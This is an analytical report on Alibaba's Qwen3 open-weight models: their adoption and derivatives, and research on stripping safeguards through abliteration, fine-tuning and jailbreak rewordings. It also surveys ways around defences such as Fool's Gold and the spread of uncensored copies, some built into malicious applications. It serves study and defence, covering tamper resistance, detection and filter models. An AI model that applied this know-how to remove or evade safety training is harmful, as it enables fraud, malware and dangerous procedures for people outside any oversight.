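# Qwen3, its uncensored derivatives and the debate over open-weight AI safety

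## What Alibaba released and why developers built on it

Qwen3 is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text and code in response to prompts. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it in April 2025 with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained models, run them on their own machines and modify them. Some developers modified the models to improve them at a narrow task. Others tried to stop them from refusing harmful requests or avoiding subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. These modified versions have made Qwen3 a common example in the debate over whether companies should publish capable models.

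A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it. By releasing Qwen3's weights, Alibaba gave up those controls over downloaded copies. Outsiders can modify the models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch because Alibaba did not release the training data.

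Training has two broad phases. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a pretrained model, often called a "base model", which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions and has not been trained to refuse them. In the second phase, the developer produces a chat-trained model by training the base model on example conversations and rewarding good answers. This phase normally includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The two phases now overlap somewhat. The Interconnects newsletter post *Qwen 3* (2025) points out that developers mix instructions and worked reasoning into the late stages of pretraining.

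Outsiders can train a released model further, which is called fine-tuning. For example, someone might fine-tune the chat-trained Qwen3-8B on a few thousand legal questions and upload the result. The upload is a derivative, and Qwen3-8B is its parent model. People also make derivatives by merging two models, editing weights directly, or compressing a model. A compressed (or "quantized") copy stores each weight less precisely. Storing Qwen3-8B's eight billion weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 shrinks them from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, which fits on an ordinary laptop, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

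### The models and the licence

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight models. Six are "dense", meaning that they use every weight to produce every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into 128 blocks, called experts, and use only 8 of them for any one token. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the machine still has to hold all the experts.

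| Model | Type | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Pretrained version released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Dense | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 8 GB | 2 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 16 GB | 4 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 28 GB | 7 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 64 GB | 16 GB | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 60 GB | 15 GB | Yes |
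| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mixture of experts | 470 GB | 118 GB | No |

The sizes in the table are simple multiplication from the parameter counts, and a running model needs some memory on top.

The two gaps in the last column are the pretrained 32B and 235B models, which Alibaba never released. Interconnects at first reported that Alibaba had released every pretrained version, and corrected itself on 4 May. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states in its abstract that all Qwen3 models are publicly accessible, but its tables include scores for the two unreleased models. The gaps matter to developers who want to modify Qwen3. At 8 billion parameters they can start from the pretrained version and decide what, if anything, the model should refuse, but at 32 billion they have to start from the chat-trained model, with whatever behavior Alibaba trained into it.

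All the released models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the work if they keep the notices and mark the files they changed. It contains no list of forbidden uses, so someone who removes a Qwen3 model's refusals and publishes the result does not breach it.

### Safety in the Technical Report

Yang and colleagues mention safety only once in their report's account of how Alibaba made Qwen3. The team built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. They do not define the safety label or say how much text they dropped because of it.

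The team describes the second phase in much more detail. The two flagship models, the 32B and the 235B, went through four stages. The team first trained them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, removing solutions that were wrong, repetitive, guessed, inconsistent, in mixed languages or too close to the test questions. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage combined step-by-step "thinking" and quick replies in a single model, using examples that ranged from coding to translation and role-play.

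One would expect to find refusal training in the fourth stage, general reinforcement learning. This stage covered more than 20 tasks, which the report groups under five capabilities: following instructions, following formats, matching human preferences, using tools, and handling specialised settings such as answering from retrieved documents. None of the five descriptions mentions declining harmful requests. The closest is preference matching, whose stated aim is to improve "helpfulness, engagement, and style".

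The evaluation chapter lists five benchmarks under the heading "Alignment Tasks". IFEval checks whether a model follows verifiable instructions, Arena-Hard and AlignBench estimate how well people would like its answers, and Creative Writing V3 and WritingBench grade its prose. The heading could mislead readers who know the word from AI safety, where alignment usually means that a system's goals and conduct match what people intend, because none of the five tests whether a model refuses to help with crimes.

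The team also wrote four tests, for false-premise questions, text length, switching between modes and tool use. The false-premise test, CounterFactQA, is the closest to a test of refusal, because the model has to notice that a question's premise is false and avoid inventing an answer. Qwen3-32B's score in thinking mode rose from 50.4 to 68.1 over the last two training stages. That gain in truthfulness doesn't show whether the model would explain how to make a weapon. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a refusal rate, a benchmark of harmful requests or any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The closing list of future work covers data, architecture and agents.

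Alibaba's main technical report on Qwen3 documents no safety evaluation, though the company may have carried one out. Outside testers later found that the chat-trained models decline some harmful requests, and Alibaba went on to publish a separate set of filter models, Qwen3Guard. The report doesn't explain where the refusals came from, so readers can only guess. The reward model that scored open-ended answers learned from human preference data, and the people who supplied it may have marked harmful answers down. The report also doesn't list all of the 20-odd training tasks, and some of the unlisted ones may have covered refusals. Earlier Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of tokens of the pretraining text, so some of their caution could have carried over.

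Alibaba trained the five smaller dense models and the 30B to imitate the outputs of larger models instead of putting them through the four stages. This method, called distillation, took about a tenth of the computing time. If Qwen3-8B refuses a request, it probably learned to do so from a larger model's outputs, but the report does not test how well refusals transferred. Because Alibaba supplied no baseline, anyone who claims that a modified Qwen3-8B has lost its safeguards needs to measure the original first.

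### Why developers chose Qwen

The most obvious reason developers built on Qwen3 is its range of sizes. Meta's Llama models had been the usual starting point for community work, but the smallest Llama 4 model, also released in April 2025, had 109 billion parameters in total, which take up about 55 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. An Interconnects post noted at the time that models of around 32 billion parameters were especially popular with people who run open models. Qwen3 included one of that size and several that needed far less memory. The post also praised the licence and the ready support in widely used software, including Hugging Face's libraries for loading models and vLLM and SGLang for serving them to many users at once. A developer could swap Qwen3 into an existing setup without writing much new code.

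Frequent releases also helped. Hugging Face is an American company whose site is the main public library of open models. Its *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as a constantly growing family of sizes, tasks and media types that developers reused as a component, with no single version accounting for its influence. Hugging Face's spring 2026 review of its library found that interest in an open model peaks almost as soon as it comes out and lasts about six weeks on average, so developers who stop releasing models lose their share quickly (Hugging Face, 2026).

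The models' quality is a less certain reason why developers built on them. Their benchmark scores were excellent, but Interconnects found them less robust in casual use than the best models of the time, and suspected that distillation had made the smaller ones better at benchmarks than at a wider range of tasks.

The most careful measurements of what followed come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face and records each model's download count daily. It identifies derivatives by the tag in which an uploader names the parent model. It counts only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads and excludes copies converted to GGUF or MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers.

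By this method, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Chinese models together took 70% that February, so nearly all of the Chinese share was Qwen. The 69% needs caution because it covers every Qwen generation and comes from the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier base of 40% or more, growing slowly, from May 2025 to March 2026. They date the start of the climb to Qwen2.5, in September 2024, so Qwen3 sped up a rise that was already under way. An earlier spike, in June 2024, was mostly spam.

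Downloads show a similar pattern. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), counted together with their compressed versions, had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for all models from Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. The original release had only four models in that size range, so the six presumably include later additions to the Qwen3 line. Among the original chat-trained models, smaller ones had far more lifetime downloads as of 23 May 2026, with 108 million for Qwen3-0.6B, 63 million for Qwen3-8B, 34.1 million for Qwen3-32B and 4.4 million for Qwen3-235B-A22B. *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026), from the same researchers' newsletter, Interconnects, judged that dethroning Qwen in adoption during 2026 "looks impossible overall".

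### How many derivatives are there?

Sources agree less on the total number of Qwen derivatives than on their share. In January 2026, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported more than 200,000, citing Hugging Face. Two months later, Hugging Face's spring review reported more than 113,000. Both numbers can be right, because Hugging Face explains that the larger count includes every model with a Qwen tag.

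Most later coverage repeats a figure from Hugging Face's summer report, dated 14 August 2026. The report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen-based derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. That pace would add 38,000 to 45,000 derivatives in seven months. The spring and summer counts differ by about 38,000, so they very likely use the same narrow definition. The autumn edition, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), came out on 30 November, and a Chinese news account of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), puts the count at more than 170,000. All of these totals cover the entire Qwen family.

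Alibaba's own number is about twice as high. The company claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 open models in an emailed statement, which *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported the day after the summer report. The article doesn't explain how the derivatives were counted. A looser definition could account for most of the gap. In March the tag-based count was nearly 1.8 times the narrow one, and the same ratio in August would have produced about 268,000. Models on ModelScope, Alibaba's own hosting site, might account for the rest.

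Alibaba's download figure has the same problem. The company claimed 3 billion downloads, which Rai says covered the past six months. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared that with the 2,045 million Hugging Face had counted for the year to date, and called the claim about a third larger. It is nearly 50% larger, and covers a shorter period. Qwen ranks first on either figure, since Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

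ATOM's stricter rules suit its purpose of tracking whose models people build on, since a thousand re-uploads of one model in a new file format would obscure that. The rules are less suited to studying altered models, because people who want an uncensored version on a home computer often download a compressed copy, which ATOM excludes. Hugging Face's figure may also undercount Qwen's derivatives. Its summer report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives. If a model built on Unsloth's copy of Qwen3 counts towards Unsloth, it is missing from Qwen's total. Any method that relies on a declared parent model will also miss derivatives whose uploaders leave that field blank.

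### What downloads leave out

Hugging Face counts each request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. Automated software tests make these requests repeatedly and tend to use small models because they load fast, which must account for some of Qwen3-0.6B's 108 million downloads. The count can also understate use. A company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers, and Lambert and Brand point out that this may register as a single download. The count also leaves out traffic through ModelScope and copies stored by cloud providers.

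They argue that the other evidence on usage tracks downloads closely. This is true of the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but less so of Qwen. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many hosted models, reports how much text each one handles. In January 2026 its leaders among open models were DeepSeek with 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%. Xiaomi's model had come out only the month before and did not have a comparable share of downloads. OpenRouter shares data on only its ten busiest open models each month, which can undercount a family like Qwen whose use is spread over dozens of versions, so the data cannot establish Qwen's true rank. They do suggest that its lead is greatest among people who download models and work on them, the same people who make derivatives.

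Most derivatives also have very few users. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of the traffic. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, some 130,000 of the 151,448 are close to unused. The large total is good evidence that Qwen models are easy to alter and republish, but much weaker evidence that many people run the results.

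## What happens to Qwen3's safeguards when the weights are changed

Qwen3's safeguards were uneven before anyone modified them. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four of the original chat-trained models with thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Switching modes doesn't change the weights, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the mode.

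The team drew harmful requests from two public collections, 1,200 from AILuminate and 440 from SORRY-Bench, and collected one response to each. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, labelled a final answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the request.

| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Increase on prompts answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
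| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

Thinking was associated with more unsafe answers at every size, but the evidence is weaker for the 8B. Its p-value of 0.0535 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, while the differences for the three smaller models are significant. Two of the study's six comparisons, necessarily including the 8B's, miss a stricter threshold that accounts for running several tests. The pattern is much clearer when harmful content in the written reasoning also counts, with increases of 5.2 to 13.4 points that are all highly significant across the four models. This is arguably the better measure for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can read the reasoning.

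Two other judges gave mostly the same result. With thinking on, SORRY-Bench's own judge found more compliance at all four sizes, and Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, gave lower safety grades at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Comparisons between sizes are less reliable because the team ran the 4B and 8B models as 4-bit compressed copies and the smaller two at 16 bits.

For scale, three commercial models in the same study gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests. The team also reworded SORRY-Bench-style requests in 20 ways. The most effective rewording got harmful help from every Qwen3 size more than 92% of the time, even with thinking off. This worst case is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a determined user could already get a lot of harmful help from these models without changing the weights.

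Alibaba's Qwen Team later published a baseline for Qwen3-4B in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), using WildJailbreak, a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. WildGuard, an outside filter model, rated 64.7% of the responses safe with thinking off and 59.0% with it on. Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B rated fewer safe, at 47.5% and 43.8%. Qwen3-4B refused only 12.9% of requests with thinking off, so most of its safe responses were something other than refusals, such as harmless answers to harmful questions.

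### Why refusal is fragile

Pretraining teaches a model chemistry, programming and how frauds work, along with everything else in its training text. Later training makes the model more likely to decline certain requests, but doesn't delete the knowledge needed to answer them. Anyone who has the weights can train the model on further examples to stop it refusing, or edit the weights to suppress refusals.

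Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on legal questions rewards good legal answers, but it doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards.

Abliteration means editing a model's weights to suppress refusal. It needs no ordinary retraining, so it takes little compute. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depended on a single direction in their internal activity, and that removing it made the models comply. *Fool's Gold* (2026), by Microsoft's Russinovich, reviews later work that found a more complicated structure in newer models, where simple edits sometimes fail. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face,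 lists abliteration, fine-tuning and merging as the general ways people remove safeguards.

### What testers found after modification

In TamperBench, the broadest independent test, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, including several from the Qwen3 family, to nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent and some malicious. For each pairing of model and method, they searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates responses from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

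All 21 models had at least one weakness, with worst-case scores above 0.74, well above where they started. Any difference in resistance between pretrained and chat-trained models ran in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so chat training can't be assumed to make a model either harder or easier to tamper with.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this for Qwen3. The study tested ten models before and after abliteration. Six were versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small Hugging Face model, with different amounts of safety work in their pretraining data. The other four were ordinary chat models for comparison: the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged which responses were refusals.

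Qwen3-14B lost none of its refusals, while the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4 and especially Llama-3.3 lost many. Qwen3-14B was also one of the study's judges, but an unreliable one, labelling almost every response to a harmful prompt as a refusal even though GPT-5 disagreed. The finding that it lost no refusals relies on GPT-5's labels, which closely matched human labels on a small sample.

Abliteration can remove most of Qwen3-14B's refusals, although an earlier test suggested that the model resists it. In that test, Agnihotri and colleagues applied one standard version of the edit while the model was running and did not search for a better one. Russinovich did search, and accepted an edit only after checking that it had removed most refusals. The original Qwen3-14B refused at least 98% of requests involving illegal goods or chemical and biological harm. After Russinovich's edit, it refused 17%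 on one benchmark and 11% on another. The earlier edit most likely missed whatever produces refusals in this model.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested modified models that people had actually published, rather than ones made in a laboratory. It gave 20 of these models, from several families, and five unmodified models 50 unsafe requests each, on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The September 2025 preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, so both pairs of figures are in circulation.

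GPT-5's judgments of whether a model had complied look sound, since they matched the author's own labels on 99.7% of a 300-response sample. The comparison with unmodified models is weaker, because five controls are too few to give a before-and-after measurement for each of the 20 derivatives, and the average isn't specific to Qwen3. Some of the prompts also concern Chinese regulations, so a model could score as "unsafe" for something other than helping with violence or fraud. Still, the 60-point gap is too large for these problems to account for. Model size made little difference, and some 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as 70-billion-parameter ones.

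### What refusal tests miss

A model that has stopped refusing may still give bad answers. Russinovich had a judge check the critical steps in responses to hazardous chemical and biological requests for "fatal" flaws, errors that would make the procedure fail as written. The abliterated Qwen3-14B made such errors in about 19% of its answers, and in 32% of its answers to the StrongREJECT requests closest to this subject. A refusal test would count all these flawed answers as successful attacks.

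StrongREJECT's rating of how good an answer looks doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Russinovich also built a version of Qwen3-14B designed to give wrong answers once someone removed its refusals. On the same requests, it scored 0.74 for apparent quality, against 0.79 for the ordinary abliterated model, yet 91% of its answers had fatal flaws. Someone who read only the StrongREJECT scores would think the two models were about equally dangerous.

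Tampering can also make a model less capable, so Hossain and colleagues capped the loss of capability. When they relaxed the cap from 10% to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no cap, some models, including Qwen3-8B, looked very harmful but may have lost too much ability to be of practical help to anyone. A high compliance rate for a small uncensored model therefore means little unless the tester also reports what the model can still do.

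None of these tests measures marginal risk, which is how much a working modified model adds to what people can already find elsewhere.

### Hardening the model before release

Many researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering, but these defences have done poorly in independent tests. TamperBench included five versions of Llama-3-8B that other teams had hardened in different ways, and all five were among the 21 models that failed. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers could confirm resistance to several hundred at most. According to Russinovich's review, other researchers have broken TAR and SEAM, two defences of this type.

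Safety work during pretraining aims to shape what a model learns about dangerous subjects, so that its caution doesn't depend on a habit added later. Agnihotri and colleagues compared filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages, and including examples of refusal. The SmolLM2 version that combined all of these methods kept refusing most harmful prompts after abliteration, with the smallest drop of the six versions. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most before the edit but then lost many of those refusals, so a model's initial refusal rate was a poor predictor of how well its refusals would survive.

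This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50 harmful prompts and a single kind of edit, the same kind that failed to affect Qwen3-14B. The study did not test fine-tuning, although one form of fine-tuning on harmful examples was typically the most severe of the nine attacks in TamperBench. The method also can't protect an existing model. According to its technical report, Alibaba labelled its pretraining text for safety, but anyone wanting a Qwen3 with this kind of protection would have to repeat the pretraining.

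### Making the modified model unreliable

Russinovich's Fool's Gold assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing the model's refusals. Before release, the developer trains the model under a simulation of that attack, so that it gives fluent but wrong answers once the refusals are gone. A typical answer gets one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature, without any sign of the error. The released model should otherwise behave normally.

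Seven of the eight models tested met the targets set in advance. Qwen3-14B had one of the strongest results, with fatal flaws in 89.9% of its answers after attack. The defence did not change its refusals or its score on a school mathematics test before any attack. The defence also held up reasonably well when Russinovich tried to undo it by fine-tuning on harmless data. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83.4% to 42.4% in that test, but mainly because the model became vaguer, and it stated no more correct details than before.

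There are several ways round it:

- **Repeated sampling.** Comparing 64 answers to each request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on Qwen3-14B, which is two out of 24. On Qwen3.5-27B, a later and separate model, the figure was 62.5%.
- **Outside information.** Fine-tuning on answers from a different uncensored model cut the rate of fatal flaws on Qwen3-14B to 29.5%, even though nobody had checked those answers.
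- **Jailbreak prompts.** Wording that persuades the unmodified model to comply doesn't trigger the false answers at all.
- **A clean copy.** If the undefended weights are already public, an attacker can simply use those.

The method can't protect Qwen3, because Alibaba published the ordinary Qwen3-14B in April 2025 and nobody has a reason to attack a defended version instead. It could only protect a future model released with it from the start. It could also give confident falsehoods to people who download a modified copy for innocent reasons. In an audit of the outputs, 6.9% of the defended model's answers might have made a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. All of these results come from the defence's inventor.

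### Detecting tampered copies

Public original weights help auditors detect whether someone has altered a model. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that compares a suspect copy with the original weights. It looks for related changes in several parts of the same layer, which tend to appear when someone removes refusals by editing the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those parts more independently. The audit takes under 15 seconds on an ordinary processor and does not require running the model or sending it harmful prompts.

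In a test on 44 public models from six families, the detection method identified all 23 that had gone through abliteration and wrongly flagged none of the other 21, which included fine-tuned, merged and distilled models. One older method wrongly flagged 17 of those 21, and another missed six of the abliterated models.

The audit's perfect score on 44 models is a good start, but it comes from the developers' own test. The tampered models in that test were abliterated, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also left open what happens when someone trains a model further after editing it. The audit requires the original model, which is easy to get for Qwen3, and it doesn't work if someone has cut parts out of the network. It would be most useful to a hosting site or a company checking a model presented as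 an ordinary fine-tune. Many uncensored models are already labeled as such in their names, and detecting them doesn't stop people from running them.

### Qwen3Guard and Alibaba's safety training

Alibaba's main published safeguard is Qwen3Guard, a separate set of filter models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that label a user's request or another model's response safe, controversial or unsafe. One version, which the Qwen Team trained on 1.19 million labelled examples, classifies complete texts. The other checks each token as the main model produces it, so an operator can cut off a harmful answer partway through. The first version's nine categories include violence, self-harm and "politically sensitive topics", which Qwen3Guard's policy defines as demonstrably false claims about governments, history or public figures.

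The Qwen3Guard filters score well, though slightly less well than the Qwen Team's reported average. The 8B version averages 90.0 on seven English tests of harmful requests, against 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. These are F1 scores, which combine how many harmful items a filter catches with how often its alarms are right. The Qwen Team calculated its own average by choosing, for each test, whichever treatment of "controversial" items scored higher, but an operator normally has to pick one setting. With either setting used for all seven tests, the average is about 86, just below PolyGuard's. On English responses, Qwen3Guard still leads, at about 84 against 79.9 for the best competitor.

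The filter's main limitation for an open-weight model is that users can leave it off, rather than its accuracy. A company that runs Qwen3 as a service can use the filter to screen what goes in and out, but someone running Qwen3 on their own computer can skip it without modifying anything.

The Qwen Team also used the filter to make a model safer from within. It trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on harmful prompts, with Qwen3Guard scoring the responses. One version earned its reward only for being safe. The other had a balanced reward that also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals. These are the results on WildJailbreak, with the last row showing GPQA, a test of advanced science questions:

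| Measure | Original Qwen3-4B | Safety-only reward | Balanced reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe by WildGuard, thinking off | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Rated safe by Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals, thinking off | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Rated safe by WildGuard, thinking on | 59.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Rated safe by Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 43.8% | 99.7% | 83.4% |
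| Refusals, thinking on | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
| GPQA score, thinking on | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The safety-only model learned to refuse nearly everything, which makes it useless as an assistant. The balanced model became far safer while refusing less than the original. However, it lost 4.7 points on GPQA with thinking on, and the two judges' safety scores for it differ by more than 11 points. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar requests.

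The experiment shows that Alibaba could have released a considerably safer Qwen3-4B with a modest loss of capability. That would have mattered most to people who use the model without modifying it. The Qwen Team measured the model right after training and did not test whether the improvement survives when someone else fine-tunes or edits the weights.

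## How uncensored versions spread and what they are used for

Usually, one person removes a model's refusals and uploads a full-size uncensored version, someone else compresses it to run on an ordinary computer, and developers build applications on the smaller copy. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the company 10a Labs, traces this process across all model families, including Qwen.

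The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 producers they already knew to be prolific. This yielded 17,727 repositories, pages that each hold the files of one model or dataset. They used GPT-5 to sort the repositories, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The other 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

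Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human labels, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also mostly finds models whose makers advertise the alteration, and would miss an altered model with an ordinary name. Two earlier counts by other researchers used different methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models.

### Why deleting the original is not enough

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts make most of the compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model. Only 24% of producers published compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest, a partly automated operation that takes requests from the public, made 36%.

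The number of copies per original varies a lot around the study's average of 2.4. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

A compressed copy is a complete model, so if the maker of an uncensored Qwen3-8B deletes it, or Hugging Face takes it down, copies under other accounts still work. Hugging Face would have to find and remove each one, and it has no control over copies on other sites or on users' own disks.

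The researchers infer from the number of copies that models persist after deletion, but they did not track deleted models to see how many copies survived. They report that one of the three largest copying accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They write that its models persist as copies elsewhere but don't say how many, and some may have become hard to find. Removing a large copying account would probably reduce availability more than removing a typical producer, though anyone could compress the surviving originals again.

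### Automation

Abliterating a model required a working knowledge of its internals until a tool published in November 2025 reduced the job to one command.

Producers had published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

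The tool accounts for only part of the increase. It was used for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month made in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Output may also have been growing during the earlier 22 months, so the average may make the jump look sharper than it was. 10a Labs counted uploads and did not test whether each model had stopped refusing requests.

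### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. The rest included erotic role-play and coding tools. Some of the demand is commercial. One AI service commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French company Mistral, and hobbyists published 73 copies of that version.

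Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The researchers link the growth to a model library from which developers can install a compressed model with a single command. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions that library, while that of 14% mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before the one-command tool existed, so a surge in new models can't have started it.

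The study classes 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classes the other 1,232, or 75%, as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It has no benign category, so a tool for summarising documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model.

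These labels describe what the software appears to be for. They don't show whether anyone used it, whether it worked or whether it hurt anybody. Most of the applications seem obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of about seven each, and a group of 109 had more than a third of the total. But criminals have little reason to publish working code on GitHub, so the count could miss the most harmful uses. The researchers also didn't test whether the malicious applications would have worked just as well with an ordinary model, or with one that a user had talked out of refusing.

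### How much of this is Qwen?

10a Labs traced 38% of the uncensored repositories to Chinese parent models and 57% to Western ones. Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese group and Meta's Llama made up 52% of the Western group, so each accounts for about 30% of the total. 10a Labs couldn't identify every parent model, so the two families are effectively tied.

Qwen's share of uncensored repositories appears to be no higher than its share of ordinary derivatives, which Lambert and Brand put at 40% or more from May 2025 and at 69% in February 2026. Their figures are monthly and leave out many compressed copies, while the 30% figure for uncensored repositories includes those copies and goes back to early 2024, when hardly anyone was uncensoring Chinese models. A fairer comparison uses data from after mid-2025, when Chinese models accounted for 43% to 51% of new uncensored repositories each quarter.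 If Qwen still made up 80% of those Chinese models, its share of new uncensored repositories was between 34% and 41%.

Qwen therefore seems no more attractive to people who want to remove safeguards than to other developers. This fits the researchers' view that producers choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. One leading producer took 61% of its parent models from Chinese families, but two others still worked mostly on Western models. Producers also favoured models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a range in which Qwen offers several versions.

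The evidence that Qwen3 itself raised the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories is weak. That share rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to a peak of 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and Qwen3's release in late April 2025 fits that timing. But the study doesn't separate Qwen3 from Qwen2.5, which was already popular, and its count includes compressed copies of older models. The share then fell slightly, although Qwen3 was still gaining users. The share also depends on Western releases, and Meta released no small Llama 4 model that April, which could have raised the Chinese share even without Qwen3. Monthly counts by parent model could settle the question, but the study doesn't give them.

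### Removing political censorship

Some people want an "uncensored" Qwen for answers about Chinese politics, not for malware. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests.

Removing political censorship is a different task from removing refusals of harmful requests. A model can refuse to discuss a protest or answer fluently with the government's version of events, and an edit that only suppresses refusals does not change the second kind of answer. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives for much the same reason, since China's policy is to shape opinion as well as block topics.

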